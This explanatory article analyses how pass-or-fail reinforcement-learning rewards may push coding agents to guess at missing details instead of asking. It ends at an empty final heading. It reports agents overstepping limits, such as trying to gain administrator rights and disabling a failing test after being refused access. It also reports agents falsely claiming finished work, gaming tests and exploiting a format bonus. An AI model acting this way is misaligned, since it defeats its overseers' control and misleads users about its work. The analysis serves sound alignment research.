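# Outcome-only rewards and the incentive for agents to guess rather than ask

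## Outcome-only rewards, guessing and asking

A language-model agent is a language model that can use tools to run commands, edit files or search the web, and that chooses each step after reading the results of the last. Developers train many such agents by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a program scores the attempt, and an update makes the behaviour in high-scoring attempts more likely. Often the score is an outcome-only reward, which is 1 if the final result passes a check and 0 otherwise. Developers like these rewards because a test suite or an answer key gives a clear result that is hard to fake. A number of researchers suspect that they also teach agents to guess at details they should have asked about, to keep trying when only a person could help, and to report unfinished work as finished.

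### The training loop

In *Rufus-Air*, Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) describe each step of the training loop for an open model with 106 billion parameters that they trained at Amazon. In the stage that trains the model as a coding agent, each task consists of a written instruction and a sandbox, an isolated environment that holds the task's files. The model has one tool, which runs a shell command and returns the output. It uses this tool to look through the files, write code, run programs and correct its errors, over tens or hundreds of commands. One complete attempt, from the prompt to the final result, is called a rollout. The training software copies the task's tests into the sandbox only after the rollout ends. It then runs them on whatever the agent has left there and returns 1.0 if they all pass and 0.0 otherwise. This score is the only reward at this stage, with no credit for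 sensible intermediate steps and no grading by a second model.

A single score carries little information, so the model makes several attempts, or rollouts, at each task. In an earlier stage, on competitive-programming problems with the same binary reward, the team sampled 64 solutions per problem. The team trained its agents with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which scores each rollout against the others on the same task. The update then makes the choices in the better rollouts more likely, and the updated model generates the next rollouts. When all the rollouts on a task pass, or all fail, there is no difference between them to learn from, so the team discards the group. It also removed in advance the tasks that the model already solved reliably and those it never solved, which left about 4,000.

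Other developers use similar rewards. The *Kwai Keye-VL-2.0 Technical Report* (2026) describes outcome-based rewards for whole attempts at fixing issues in software repositories. *CodeMidas* (2026), a method for building coding tasks from existing code, combines GRPO with rewards from running tests.

Some rewards give partial credit. *A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compares the all-or-nothing rule with a reward proportional to the share of tests passed. Under the reward in *Bench2Robust* (2026), a training scheme for tool-using agents, an agent that fails to complete a task can still earn up to 0.3 for the required actions it did take. But this kind of partial credit rewards steps toward completion, not stopping. The *Bench2Robust* reward has no positive term for an agent that correctly declines a task it cannot complete.

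Nobody in the Rufus-Air coding loop plays the user. The agent can use the shell tool to reach files and programs, but not a person. If it asked a question and stopped, it would get no reply, and the tests would run on unfinished work.

### A date parser with no date format

Suppose a coding agent must write a date parser, a function that turns text such as "03/04/2025" into a calendar date. Neither the specification nor the agent's files show which date format to use. Most readers in London would take the string to mean 3 April, most in New York would take it to mean March 4, and some systems put the year first. The hidden tests assume one format. Suppose also that the agent passes those tests 30% of the time if it guesses without asking (an invented figure, used to illustrate the arithmetic).

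An agent that picks a format and writes the parser scores 0.3 on average. An agent that writes "Does the day or the month come first?" and ends its attempt there scores 0, because the tests fail without a parser. Guessing would still score higher on average if it passed only 3% of the time. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point about exams that give no marks for a blank.

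The filters developers usually apply probably would not catch such a defective task. A pass rate of 30% can result from a hard task or from a specification that lacks a detail, and a filter that keeps tasks with both successful and failed attempts, like the one in *CodeMidas*, keeps both kinds. Such a filter does remove tasks on which every guess fails, so the underspecified tasks that remain are those on which guessing sometimes works. How many of these real training sets contain is an open question, though *CodeMidas* cites two collections of software tasks whose makers discuss gaps in specifications.

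### What an agent can do instead of finishing properly

An agent guesses when it settles a missing or ambiguous detail by assumption and carries on. Guessing in this sense is not necessarily careless, and sometimes it is what the user would have wanted. An agent that finds the answer for itself is not guessing, as when it opens a neighbouring file, sees forty dates written day first and uses the same format. *HIL-BENCH* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026), which tests whether agents ask for help when they need it, treats asking as necessary only when the agent cannot resolve the missing or ambiguous detail by exploration or inference.

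An agent asks a clarifying question to get a detail of that kind from the user. When it abstains, it declines to answer and requests nothing, as in "I don't know" or "I can't write this parser". In the date-parser task the two responses look alike at first because neither includes any code, but a question can lead to a better answer if somebody replies, while an abstention ends the exchange. The reply can come from a person or from a simulated user, a program (usually another language model) that answers the agent's questions during training or testing.

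Khebour and Krishnaswamy (2026), in *When to Ask, When to Answer*, built a training environment whose scoring shows this difference. A shopper uses a phrase such as "that jacket" that fits several objects, and the model must either name one or ask about an attribute such as brand or position. A scripted user answers truthfully. A correct identification earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 1, and each question loses 0.1. With two candidates left, a guess is right half the time and so averages 0. Asking a question that distinguishes the two and then picking correctly earns 0.9. The question improves the score only through the later answer it makes possible. An abstention leads to no later answer, so it earns credit only if the scoring rule grants it directly. An experiment in which a model learns to stop saying "I don't know" is therefore weaker evidence than it may seem that the model would also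 stop asking questions.

An agent can have a complete specification and still be blocked. For example, it may know the date format but be unable to write to the folder. It can then escalate, which means reporting the obstacle to a person and either asking for help or handing over the task. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, gave coding agents an escalation tool that ends the run and files a ticket describing the obstacle, what the agent has tried and the help it needs.

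The opposite failure is over-persistence, in which the agent keeps trying after its own observations show that only outside help can restore progress. In one run recorded by Chen and colleagues, an agent had to fix a bug in a source folder that only the system administrator's account could change. Within five steps the agent had seen its edit fail, checked who owned the folder and been refused a change of permissions. It went on to retry the write, attempt to gain administrator rights and disable the failing test, and it stopped only when it ran out of steps. Trying before it has such evidence is ordinary diligence, and an agent that hands the task over at the first error, when a retry would have cleared it, has stopped too soon.

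The incentive here is weaker than in the date-parser case. If success is impossible, persisting and escalating both score 0, so an outcome-only reward favors neither. A tendency to persist would have to come from other training tasks, where another attempt sometimes passed.

The last behaviour is the false completion claim, a report that the task is done or verified when the record does not support it. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) describe a real session in which a user complained of missing database tables, and the agent added code and wrote that the tables would now exist. After a restart the same errors came back, because the agent's routine had discarded every database instruction it was meant to run. In a separate sample of 435 work reports, the team found at least one unfaithful claim in 37.24%. That figure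 also counts misreported observations and faulty technical explanations.

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) checks an agent's final report against the record of its actions. This can catch, for example, an agent that claims to have read a file it never opened. The check doesn't require judging the agent's intent, and it works even when the task succeeded. It also distinguishes false completion claims from hallucinations, which researchers judge against the input or facts about the world.

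False completion claims fit the simple argument least well. If tests on the final files decide the whole score, the wording of the agent's report doesn't affect it. An agent that delivers a broken parser scores 0 whether it writes "all done" or "I was unsure of the format". The reward can favour a false report only if part of the score depends on the report, as when a person or another model grades what the agent wrote. Smyth and colleagues similarly write that a single score at the end of an attempt does not inherently favour overclaiming, but could if reports that look successful earn reward for incomplete work.

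### Three claims

The date-parser argument is easy to accept and easy to stretch. People draw at least three claims from it:

1. An outcome-only reward gives guessing a higher expected score than asking.
2. Training on such a reward makes a model guess more than it otherwise would.
3. Such training explains why released agents guess, over-persist and make false completion claims.

One can work out whether a reward favours guessing without training a model, by writing down what the agent could do, how likely each option is to pass and how much asking a question reduces the reward, then comparing the totals. *SEVA* (2026), a work on training models to check claims against sources, concludes that in its setting binary reward "effectively pays for lucky guesses". The result depends on the reward rule, however. The calculation favours guessing for a date parser with nobody to consult, but it favours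 asking for Khebour and Krishnaswamy's shopper. To apply it to a real agent, one also has to know which reward the developer used, and one has to rely on the developer's account for that.

A reward can favour a behaviour and still teach very little, so arithmetic alone cannot show that a model learns what the reward favours. In the software tasks of *A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, an agent's success rate was 4% before training with the all-or-nothing reward and 4.2% after. Success rate does not measure guessing, however, and the agent's habits may have changed in ways it does not show.

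A trained agent that guesses may have done so before training, since earlier studies cited by Khebour and Krishnaswamy found that language models already tend to answer early where a person would ask. Evidence that the reward causes guessing is more persuasive when an experiment trains two copies of one model on the same tasks with different rewards and counts the guesses. Even then, the result applies only to that model and those tasks. Khebour and Krishnaswamy's model, for instance, has about 7 billion parameters, far fewer than the one at Amazon.

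The claim about released agents is the hardest to establish, because tests can show how often such an agent guesses or over-persists, and under what conditions, but the same behaviour could have several sources. The Rufus-Air model went through eight stages of training, starting with imitation of example answers and ending with a reward that another model had learned from human preferences. Either of these stages could affect how readily the model asks. The harness, the software that supplies a model's instructions, tools and step limit, also matters. Chen and colleagues changed how often agents used up their budgets by adding an escalation tool and instructions for its use, without retraining. They call over-persistence "a side effect of training for completion", which may well be right, but they tested finished models and did not vary the training. Smyth and colleagues discuss reward for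 apparent success as a possible cause of overclaiming but do not test it.

Developers are better placed, because they know the reward and can watch the behaviour change during training. Chang and colleagues report that, while training their model to search the web, they gave it a bonus for answering in the required format. They withdrew the bonus after the model learned to earn it by guessing without searching. This is direct testimony that a reward taught a model to guess, but the bonus was for format and was added to a score for correctness, and there was no parallel run for comparison. For a released agent, the strongest evidence would be a developer's comparison, in the same harness, of two versions that differ only in whether asking could earn reward during training.

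## When guessing scores higher than asking

Whether an outcome-only reward gives guessing a higher expected score than asking is a matter of arithmetic. Suppose an agent lacks a detail it needs, and its best guess would pass the check with probability p. A pass earns 1 and a failure costs c. If the agent asks a question instead, the attempt ends there and earns a. The guess scores p − c(1 − p) on average, and this is more than a whenever

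p > (a + c) / (1 + c).

An outcome-only reward gives no penalty for a failure and no credit for an unanswered question, so a and c are both 0, and so is the threshold. Guessing is therefore the better choice whenever it has any chance of passing.

The agent with the date parser has a 30% chance of guessing correctly, so to make it ask, a developer would have to raise the threshold for guessing above 0.3. A penalty of 0.5 for each failure would raise it to 0.5/1.5, or about 0.33, and the guess would then average −0.05. A reward of 0.4 for asking would also work.

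### Observation 1

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai and colleagues prove a general form of the zero-threshold case (Observation 1). They call a grader binary if it scores every response 0 or 1 and every abstention 0. If a test-taker knows that the grader is binary but not which answers it accepts, abstaining is never optimal, whatever the test-taker believes about the accepted answers.

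The proof relies on the fact that there are finitely many possible responses and every grader the test-taker might face accepts at least one that is not an abstention. The acceptance probabilities of the non-abstaining responses therefore add up to at least 1, so at least one of these responses has a probability above 0 of being accepted. Its expected score is also above 0, while every abstention scores 0.

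The proof holds whether the test-taker is uncertain about what the grader accepts because it doesn't know a fact or because the specification never mentions the date format. It therefore covers the date parser, although Kalai and colleagues exclude ambiguous requests from their definition of an error. (Their example is a user who asks about phones, meaning landlines, and gets an answer about cellphones.) The proof doesn't require the test-taker to be knowledgeable or well calibrated, but it does assume that some response would pass, and that the test-taker responds once and gets no reply. Both assumptions can fail for an agent.

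Kalai and colleagues also checked how ten influential benchmarks score uncertainty. Nine use binary grading and give no credit for "I don't know". One of the nine is SWE-bench, where a model has to fix a real software issue and gets credit if its fix passes the unit tests, so admitting uncertainty scores the same as submitting a broken fix. The tenth is WildBench, where a language model grades replies to real user chats on a ten-point scale. Its instructions give 5 or 6 to a fair reply with factual errors and 3 or 4 to a reply that doesn't help, so even there "I don't know" may score below a wrong answer.

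These benchmarks are tests, however, and the survey can't show which rewards developers use in training. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, argue that test scores still shape models, because developers use them to choose data, methods and finished models. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini has slightly higher plain accuracy than its GPT-5-mini. o4-mini answers almost everything and gets more than three quarters wrong, while GPT-5-mini makes many fewer errors because it often abstains. A developer who picked models by accuracy could therefore end up with one that guesses, even if no training reward had favoured guessing.

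### Confidence targets

Kalai and colleagues propose penalizing wrong answers and telling the model how large the penalty is. The instructions state a confidence target t. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t). Putting a = 0 and c = t/(1 − t) into the formula gives a threshold of exactly t, so guessing has a higher expected score than "I don't know" only when the probability that the answer is right exceeds t. The penalty is 1 for a target of 0.5, 3 for a target of 0.75 (the 2025 paper mistakenly prints 2), and 9 for a target of 0.9.

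Giving credit for abstention has the same effect. If "I don't know" scores t and errors score 0, the threshold is again t. The two rules are equivalent, because subtracting t from every score in the second and dividing by 1 − t gives the first.

The 2026 article tests what happens when a question states the credit for abstaining. It applies a simple method for reducing errors to four frontier models: each model answers twice and abstains if the two answers disagree. With ordinary SimpleQA questions, this reduced errors but also lowered accuracy, from 0.71 to 0.61 for Gemini 3 Pro and from 0.49 to 0.42 for GPT-5. When the question stated the credit for abstaining, the same method raised every model's score at each of the three targets above. Without the method, all four models scored below zero at the two higher targets after conversion to the penalty scale, which is worse than a model that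 never answered. They guessed too often even though their instructions specified when guessing would lower their expected score. Kalai and colleagues concede that real users rarely state a confidence threshold.

For an agent that could ask, a confidence target has a further weakness, because it depends on p alone. If the agent would pass both the date parser and a hard algorithm with a complete specification 30% of the time, a target of 0.5 favours stopping on both, but a question would help only with the parser. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026), a decision framework for assistants that may act unprompted, contains a related warning that a rule comparing a fixed threshold with the probability that a user needs help is not guaranteed to be optimal, since the value of acting can depend on other things. The agent needs to know how much better it would do with the answer, which matters only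 if it can get one.

### When somebody answers

Suppose now that a user replies and the agent carries on. Let q be its chance of passing after the reply, and let the question cost k. Asking scores q − k, so with no penalty for failure it beats guessing when

q − k > p.

For the date parser, suppose three formats are equally likely and the agent writes a working parser 90% of the time once it knows which one to use. Then q is 0.9, and a third of 0.9 gives the 30% chance that a blind guess succeeds. If the penalty for asking a question is 0.05, asking scores 0.85 and guessing scores 0.3. Guessing scores higher only if the penalty is more than 0.6.

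The agent, the gap in the specification and the pass-or-fail tests are the same as before. When nobody replies, guessing scores 0.3 and asking scores 0. When somebody does, asking scores 0.85 and guessing still scores 0.3. The all-or-nothing test is therefore only partly responsible for the incentive to guess, because it has this effect only when a question cannot lead to a pass. This is consistent with Observation 1, which compares ways of responding that use only the information the test-taker already has. *CAPTURE* (2026), a work on assistants that learn a user's preferences, places the same limit on one of its results. That result does not extend to rules that allow the agent to ask, because asking changes the information available.

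A penalty for failure strengthens the case for asking. If each failure subtracts c from the score, whether or not the agent has asked, asking scores higher when (1 + c)(q − p) > k. In Khebour and Krishnaswamy's shopping task, where c is 1, the left side is 2 × 0.5 = 1 for a question that separates the last two candidates, ten times the deduction k for asking it.

Asking also helps only if the reply is useful. If the user doesn't know the date format either, q is no higher than p, and asking brings a penalty with no benefit. If the user names the wrong format one time in five and the agent always follows the reply, q falls from 0.9 to 0.72, which is still far better than guessing. An agent that was already 95% sure of the format would do better to ignore such an unreliable user. *CAPTURE* treats the reply as a signal that is sometimes wrong and that the agent takes a fixed penalty to receive.

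*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant built around this comparison. Before each move, the assistant lists several things the user might mean, simulates the answers the user might give to a question, and estimates how good its result would be after each answer. It asks only if the expected value of asking, minus a penalty for asking, exceeds the value of acting at once. In this framework, if there is no penalty and the assistant weighs enough possible actions, asking can't hurt, because the assistant can still do what it would have done without asking.

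They also explain why the assistant should not always ask the question that would reduce its uncertainty most, since the answer can resolve a lot of uncertainty that doesn't matter to the task. Suppose an agent is trained on tests, and the user cares how the parser words its error messages, but no test checks the wording. The agent may be quite unsure what the user wants, but asking wouldn't raise its chance of passing, so the reward favours guessing even though somebody is there to answer. Adding a simulated user to training thus creates an incentive to ask only about details that affect the score.

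In *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play* (Berant, Chen and colleagues, 2025), an assistant answers ambiguous questions for a simulated user. Its reward is the accuracy of the final answer, minus α for each clarifying question and β for each word of the answer. If a clarifying question would raise expected accuracy by δ, asking scores higher than answering directly when α is less than δ. This is equivalent to the condition above, with δ in place of q − p and α in place of k. The prompt gives the assistant the values of α and β, much as a confidence target gives a model the penalty for a mistake.

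The β term allows for answering more than one interpretation at once, which the simple comparison leaves out. For example, an assistant asked how many national basketball championships Louisville has can give both the men's and the women's totals. This is better than a single answer if the gain in accuracy outweighs the extra words. A coding agent can sometimes do something similar by letting the caller choose the date format, but this won't satisfy hidden tests that call the parser without specifying a format and expect one particular result.

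These comparisons are all between average scores, which don't determine how a training update treats individual scores. On a single attempt, an agent that guesses correctly scores 1, while one that asks and then succeeds scores 1 − k. Berant and colleagues avoid training on lucky guesses by choosing the action sequence with the highest average reward across the possible meanings.

### Hidden question costs

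Discounting can penalize questions even when the developer leaves them out of the reward formula. It multiplies a reward by a factor γ, slightly below 1, for every step the agent takes before the reward arrives. *Proactive Service Agents* values a question as the immediate reward for asking plus the discounted value of what follows the answer. If a question and its reply delay the result by n steps, asking beats guessing only when γⁿq > p, which is equivalent to subtracting a penalty of (1 − γⁿ)q from the value of asking.

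With γ at 0.95 and a delay of two steps, discounting lowers the expected reward for asking by about 0.09 in the date parser example. Asking still scores higher there, at about 0.81 against 0.3 for guessing. But an agent that has seen a few dates in a neighbouring file could have a guess that passes 85% of the time. Asking would raise that to 90%, a gain of 0.05, which is smaller than the loss from the delay, so discounting discourages the agent from asking just to confirm a guess that is already likely to pass.

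A step limit lowers q instead. Suppose a run may last 30 steps, and a question and its reply use two of them. If one in ten of the attempts that would have passed needed those last two steps, q drops from 0.9 to 0.81. This again reduces the expected score from asking by 0.09, though the reward includes no explicit penalty. The reduction grows during the run, because an agent that asks at the start has most of its steps left to act on the reply, while one that explores for 29 steps before noticing the gap can't use a reply at all. For that agent, asking scores 0, so any guess with a chance of passing is better, even if a helpful user is available. This is a problem because an agent often has to explore before it can tell whether a question is necessary.

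### When no guess can pass

Observation 1 assumes that some response would earn a 1. If none would, p is 0, and guessing and asking tie at 0 when there is no penalty for a wrong guess and no credit for stopping. In their 2026 article, Kalai and colleagues list unlisted birthdays and impossible questions among those that will stay unanswerable, and conclude that accuracy scores still favour guessing. That is correct for the birthday, because a random date is right about once in 365 tries. For an impossible question, the scores are tied if the grader would reject every answer.

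An exact tie is easily broken. A small penalty for each step, or any penalty for failure, makes it better to stop early. Partial credit for attempted actions, like that in *Bench2Robust*, can make it better to continue, and so can the agent's uncertainty. During a run, a folder that the agent cannot write to may look just like one that it could access another way. If one in fifty such folders in training can be opened after further attempts, persisting earns an average of 0.02, while handing over the task earns 0. The agent could therefore have a slight incentive to persist on a hopeless task because it can't tell that task from a nearly hopeless one.

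The tie also depends on nobody being available to help. If an administrator could open the folder on request, p would still be 0 but q might be 0.9, and asking would be much better than guessing, even after any reasonable penalty for the request.

### When the checker can be fooled

Suppose the agent has failed and must either claim success or admit failure in its final report. Let f be the probability that the checker accepts a false claim, d the penalty if the checker rejects it, and h the credit for admitting failure. The false claim has the higher expected score when f > (h + d)/(1 + d), which is the opening formula with different letters.

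When tests on the files decide the whole score, f and h are both 0, so the agent has no reason either to lie or to tell the truth about its work. It also has no reason to mention that it guessed the date format, although the user would much rather know.

A checker that reads the report can change this. If a language model grades the attempt and accepts one false claim in twenty, lying scores 0.05 on average and honesty scores 0. A penalty just above 0.05 for each false claim the grader catches would remove the advantage, but if the grader accepted half of all false claims, the penalty would have to exceed 1. How often graders accept false claims about agents' work has to be measured. Kalai and colleagues surveyed ten benchmarks, four of which use language models for grading, and warn that such graders sometimes mark incorrect answers as correct, including long wrong answers to mathematical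 problems.

An agent can also game tests, but through the files it writes. For example, a parser that recognises only the dates in the tests will pass them but fail in use. The agent would pass whatever its report contained, so the reward encourages the bad parser but neither encourages nor discourages the false claim in the report.

### Would the user simply continue the conversation?

People who have used these agents may find the argument artificial. When an agent asks which date format to use, the user types "day first" and the agent continues the task. The question only causes a pause, so scoring it as a failure seems mistaken.

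This is a fair description of use, but the incentive depends on what happens in training. The later turns count only if something supplies a reply, the rollout continues after it, and the final score applies to the question as well as to the work that followed. Amazon's Rufus-Air coding loop doesn't meet the first condition, because nobody plays the user. A developer could also record long conversations but lose the benefit by scoring each turn separately. If the tests run as soon as the agent hands control back to the user, the turn with the question scores 0, however well the next one goes. When all three conditions are met, asking scores q − k, and the objection holds.

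It may also support guessing, however. A user who would answer a question would presumably also correct a wrong guess, and if training counts the answer, it should count the correction too. Suppose that after a failed guess the user explains what was wrong, the agent's score drops by a penalty r, and the second try passes with probability q. Guessing first now scores p + (1 − p)(q − r). With no penalty for corrections, the date parser scores 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.9, or 0.93, compared with 0.85 for asking, because the agent gets two chances to pass and needs no help 30% of the time. Guessing first remains better until the penalty exceeds about 0.11.

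Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested their assistant on ambiguous factual questions with a simulated user, first in a version where the assistant's answer ended the conversation and then in one where the user could correct it. With the smallest model they used, the assistant asked fewer questions when corrections were possible, and it needed less clarification overall, even counting the corrections. The other methods they tried asked more. Answering first is sensible when the user can correct a wrong answer and doesn't indicate a bad incentive, so a count of unasked questions can't by itself show that an agent is guessing too much.

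The result depends on mistakes being easy to correct. In that experiment, messages were penalized only for length beyond a word limit, and a wrong answer did no damage while the user was correcting it. A wrong date parser does almost as little harm if the user spots the mistake the same afternoon. But if it has been swapping days and months in a customer database for six weeks, r is very large, and asking at the start would have been much better. A reward computed from tests at the end of the run is the same in both cases.

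## How reinforcement learning turns scores into habits

Training changes a model only through updates based on particular rollouts, so the model can keep a habit that scores badly if those updates rarely affect it. The model can also fail to learn a habit that would score well because it never tries the behavior. Algebra gives the size and direction of a single update, but any claim about how a network with billions of parameters will behave after many updates is a hypothesis until someone tests it.

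### From a score to an update

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced GRPO to train a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems. An older method, proximal policy optimization, trains a second model to predict how well an attempt will score and compares the actual score with the prediction. GRPO drops the second model and uses the group's average reward instead. The training software subtracts that average from each attempt's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. For attempt i with reward rᵢ, the result, called the advantage, is

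Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r).

The update then makes every token (a word or part of a word) in the attempt more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative, in proportion to the advantage's size. The advantages in a group always add up to zero, so whether the update makes a question more or less likely depends on how the other attempts in the group scored.

### Eight attempts at the date parser

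Suppose the agent makes eight attempts at the date parser. In seven it picks a format, and two of those happen to match the hidden tests. In the eighth it asks whether the day or the month comes first, and the attempt ends with a reward of 0. In *From Reward Engineering to Data-Centric Reinforcement Learning for Effective Agentic Visual Tool Use* (2026), agents that work with images also earn nothing for a rollout with no parseable answer. Suppose instead that a simulated user replies and the eighth attempt passes.

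| Attempts | Advantage if the question ends the attempt | Advantage if a user answers and the attempt passes |
|---|---|---|
| Two lucky guesses | +1.73 each | +1.29 each |
| Five wrong guesses | −0.58 each | −0.77 each |
| One question | −0.58 | +1.29 |
| Average of the seven guesses | +0.08 | −0.18 |

If asking a question ends the attempt, the rewards have a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.433. The update treats the question like a wrong guess, since both scored 0. Asking becomes less likely relative to guessing only because two of the guesses passed. If a user answers the question, the mean rises to 0.375 and the standard deviation to 0.484. The question then gets the same advantage as a lucky guess, and the average advantage across all the guesses is negative.

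A single group can mislead because the agent was assumed to write a working parser only 90% of the time once it knows the format. One answered question in ten therefore still ends in failure and gets −0.58, the same as if nobody had replied. Averaged over both outcomes, with the other seven attempts unchanged, the question gets +1.10. If each question also lowers the reward by 0.05, a successful one gets +1.22 and a lucky guess +1.33, so the update still reinforces the lucky guess slightly more, and asking scores higher on average only because most guesses fail.

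The update also favours whichever format the lucky guesses used. If most hidden tests across the training set require the same format, the model can learn it and guess better. If the required format varies and nothing in the files indicates which one is needed, the updates toward particular formats should roughly cancel out, but guessing a format will still have scored better than stopping.

### Groups that give no signal

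If every attempt in a group gets the same reward, all the advantages are zero. *Explore More, Drift Less* (2026) gives the probability of avoiding this. If each of n attempts passes independently with probability p, the group contains both passes and failures with probability

1 − pⁿ − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If the model solves a hard task 5% of the time, the chance that a group contains at least one success is 34% with groups of eight and 81% with groups of 32. For the date parser, where guesses pass 30% of the time, the chance is 94% with groups of eight. An underspecified task on which guessing sometimes works therefore provides a lot of reward signal. An impossible task provides none, so the model learns neither to persist nor to escalate from it. A group in which every attempt ends with a question also provides no signal, so the reward would not push a model that always asked and stopped to start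 guessing.

Such groups can still change the model. According to *VeriGate* (2026), any penalty for drifting from a reference model still applies to them, which can cause drift or even unlearning on hard tasks.

The rewards also have to be exactly equal, because dividing by the standard deviation rescales any difference, however small. In its software-repair training, *Explore More, Drift Less* gives 0 to a patch that fails the tests and −0.2 to an attempt that produces no patch. Suppose seven of eight attempts submit wrong patches and one stops to ask a question without submitting one. The question's advantage is then −2.65, over four times as strong as the −0.58 it got in the date-parser group. A penalty of 0.01 would give the same figure. On a bug the agent cannot fix, this rule favours submitting any patch over handing the task back.

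A small penalty for asking questions has the same effect on easy tasks. If all eight attempts pass and one loses 0.05 for a needless question, that attempt also gets −2.65. The update discourages the needless question about twice as strongly as it encourages the useful one. The developer may want to discourage needless questions, but the strength of the discouragement has little to do with the 0.05 in the reward formula. It depends on the version of GRPO. *The Halt Vector* (2026), a work on training models to reason more briefly, only subtracts the mean, which would give the needless question −0.04.

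*Explore More, Drift Less* argues that sparse rewards need not stop agents from learning long tasks. Its main experiment trained an open model with 14 billion parameters on AppWorld, a simulation of nine everyday applications such as Gmail and Spotify. An attempt earned 1 if it passed every test and 0 otherwise. With groups of 32 attempts, the success rate on the standard test tasks rose from 22.8% to 79.5% under the same step limit. With groups of eight, the success rate was 16.4 points lower, but that run also used a quarter as many attempts, so the difference may partly reflect less practice. Each variant had only one training run. Still, the result is good evidence that an all-or-nothing reward can teach an agent to complete long tasks. Its relevance to whether agents learn to ask depends on what the tasks contain.

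### Questions that never come up

A training update can change how likely a model is to ask a question only through the attempts the model makes. Li, Wu and Meng (2026) note in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* that their reward for informative questions provides no signal when an attempt contains none. If a model asks in one attempt in 100, about 8% of groups of eight attempts will include a question, and 28% of groups of 32. If it asks in one attempt in 1,000, the figures are 0.8% and 3%.

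A simple model shows how this affects the speed of learning. Let s be the share of attempts in which the agent asks, x the average score for asking and p the average score for guessing. The overall average is sx + (1 − s)p. Its gradient with respect to the log-odds of asking, which is what a plain update follows, is

s(1 − s)(x − p).

Whether training pushes an agent toward asking or guessing depends only on which scores higher, but the strength of the push also depends on how often the agent does each. For the same difference in score, the push is about 250 times weaker when the agent asks once in 1,000 attempts than when it asks half the time. If a developer trains an agent for months with nobody to answer its questions and then adds a simulated user, the agent's behavior may therefore change little at first, even though asking now scores much higher.

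GRPO partly compensates by dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If one attempt in a group of 32 asks a question, gets an answer and passes while all the others fail, its advantage is √31, or about 5.6. But this helps only if at least one attempt in the group asks.

Developers can check for this problem before training. *The Halt Vector* scores stored attempts under a proposed reward and counts the problems on which all eight attempts score the same, to avoid wasting computing power on a reward that gives the model nothing to learn from. Developers could also count how many groups of attempts include one in which the agent asks a question, and in how many of those groups asking scored better than guessing.

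### One advantage for the whole attempt

Suppose an agent opens the wrong file, asks about the date format, gets an answer, runs a failing command three times and finally writes a parser that passes. If training assigns a single advantage to the whole attempt, it reinforces the question and the three failed commands equally. If the parser instead fails because of a bug unrelated to the date format, training makes the question less likely along with every other step. *Beneficial Reasoning Behaviors in Agentic Search and Effective Post-training to Obtain Them* (2025) describes this kind of setup, in which every step of a search agent's rollout gets the same reward and advantage.

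This makes the signal noisy but does not reverse it. Over enough attempts, useful questions should appear more often in successes than in failures, while useless commands should appear about equally often in both. Training may not last long enough for the difference to show. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Not Every User Says It All*, try to avoid the wait by giving separate credit to individual turns, as do Li and colleagues.

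The noise could affect which questions an agent asks as well as how many. *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents* (2026) considers a medical agent whose reward is the value of its final decision minus a penalty for each request for information. The reward doesn't identify which request changed the decision, or show whether a good decision was based on inadequate evidence. The paper argues that such an agent might commit to a decision after one question, or escalate broadly without gathering the findings that would justify it.

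*Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (2026) reports a similar result from an actual training run. A model trained with GRPO to question users about their preferences, and rewarded only at the end, settled on fixed sequences of questions regardless of the replies. On one set of mathematics problems, its later questions never adapted to what the user had said. The paper attributes this to the difficulty of assigning credit from a sparse reward. That is plausible, but the system it compared with GRPO also had a separate model of the user's preferences and more detailed supervision. The paper acknowledges that a cleaner test would hold the preference model fixed.

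### Habits from tasks that need no questions

A model uses the same weights for every task, so an update on one task can change what it does on another. In *DeepSeekMath*, reinforcement learning used only questions from two collections of English mathematics problems, yet the model improved on every benchmark tested, including Chinese ones. These gains were in mathematical skill, though, rather than in a habit such as asking for clarification.

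When most training tasks are fully specified, a model may learn the overly broad rule "don't ask" rather than "don't ask when the specification is complete". Training is right to discourage questions on fully specified tasks, because a question that ends the attempt scores lower than carrying on, and a question that somebody answers uses up steps without raising the chance of success. The algebra does not determine which rule the model learns. A model can in principle tell the two kinds of task apart, but if the training set contains no task on which asking improves the score, the reward gives it no incentive to.

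AppWorld is a training environment of this sort. The agent can't talk to its roughly 100 simulated users because, according to *ProST* (2025), they are records in a database, with 370,000 rows in 101 tables holding their orders, messages and other data. In *AppWorld-UL*, Chen, Trivedi and colleagues (2026) define an autonomous task as one whose instruction and starting state contain all the necessary information. To create a need for a user, they had to remove or change details in AppWorld's tasks and give the missing information to a simulated user whom the agent can question. *Explore More, Drift Less* used the original tasks, and its software-repair agents had a command line but no user. Its agents had nobody to ask, so its success doesn't count against the worry that outcome-only rewards discourage asking. It doesn't support that worry either, because the study didn't measure how the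 trained agents behave when a detail is missing.

Earlier work on AppWorld offers a partial counterexample. *Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Interactive LLM Agents* (2025) reports that its agent learned to consult the applications' documentation and avoid unwarranted assumptions, even though its reward, the share of tests passed, scored only the outcome. When the agent can look up a missing fact, checking raises its chance of passing, so the reward favours checking over guessing. When the documentation has no answer, such an agent might ask, if it has learned to find out before acting. It might equally keep searching or settle for the closest match, if it has learned that the answer is always somewhere in the environment.

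### What can slow the loss of asking

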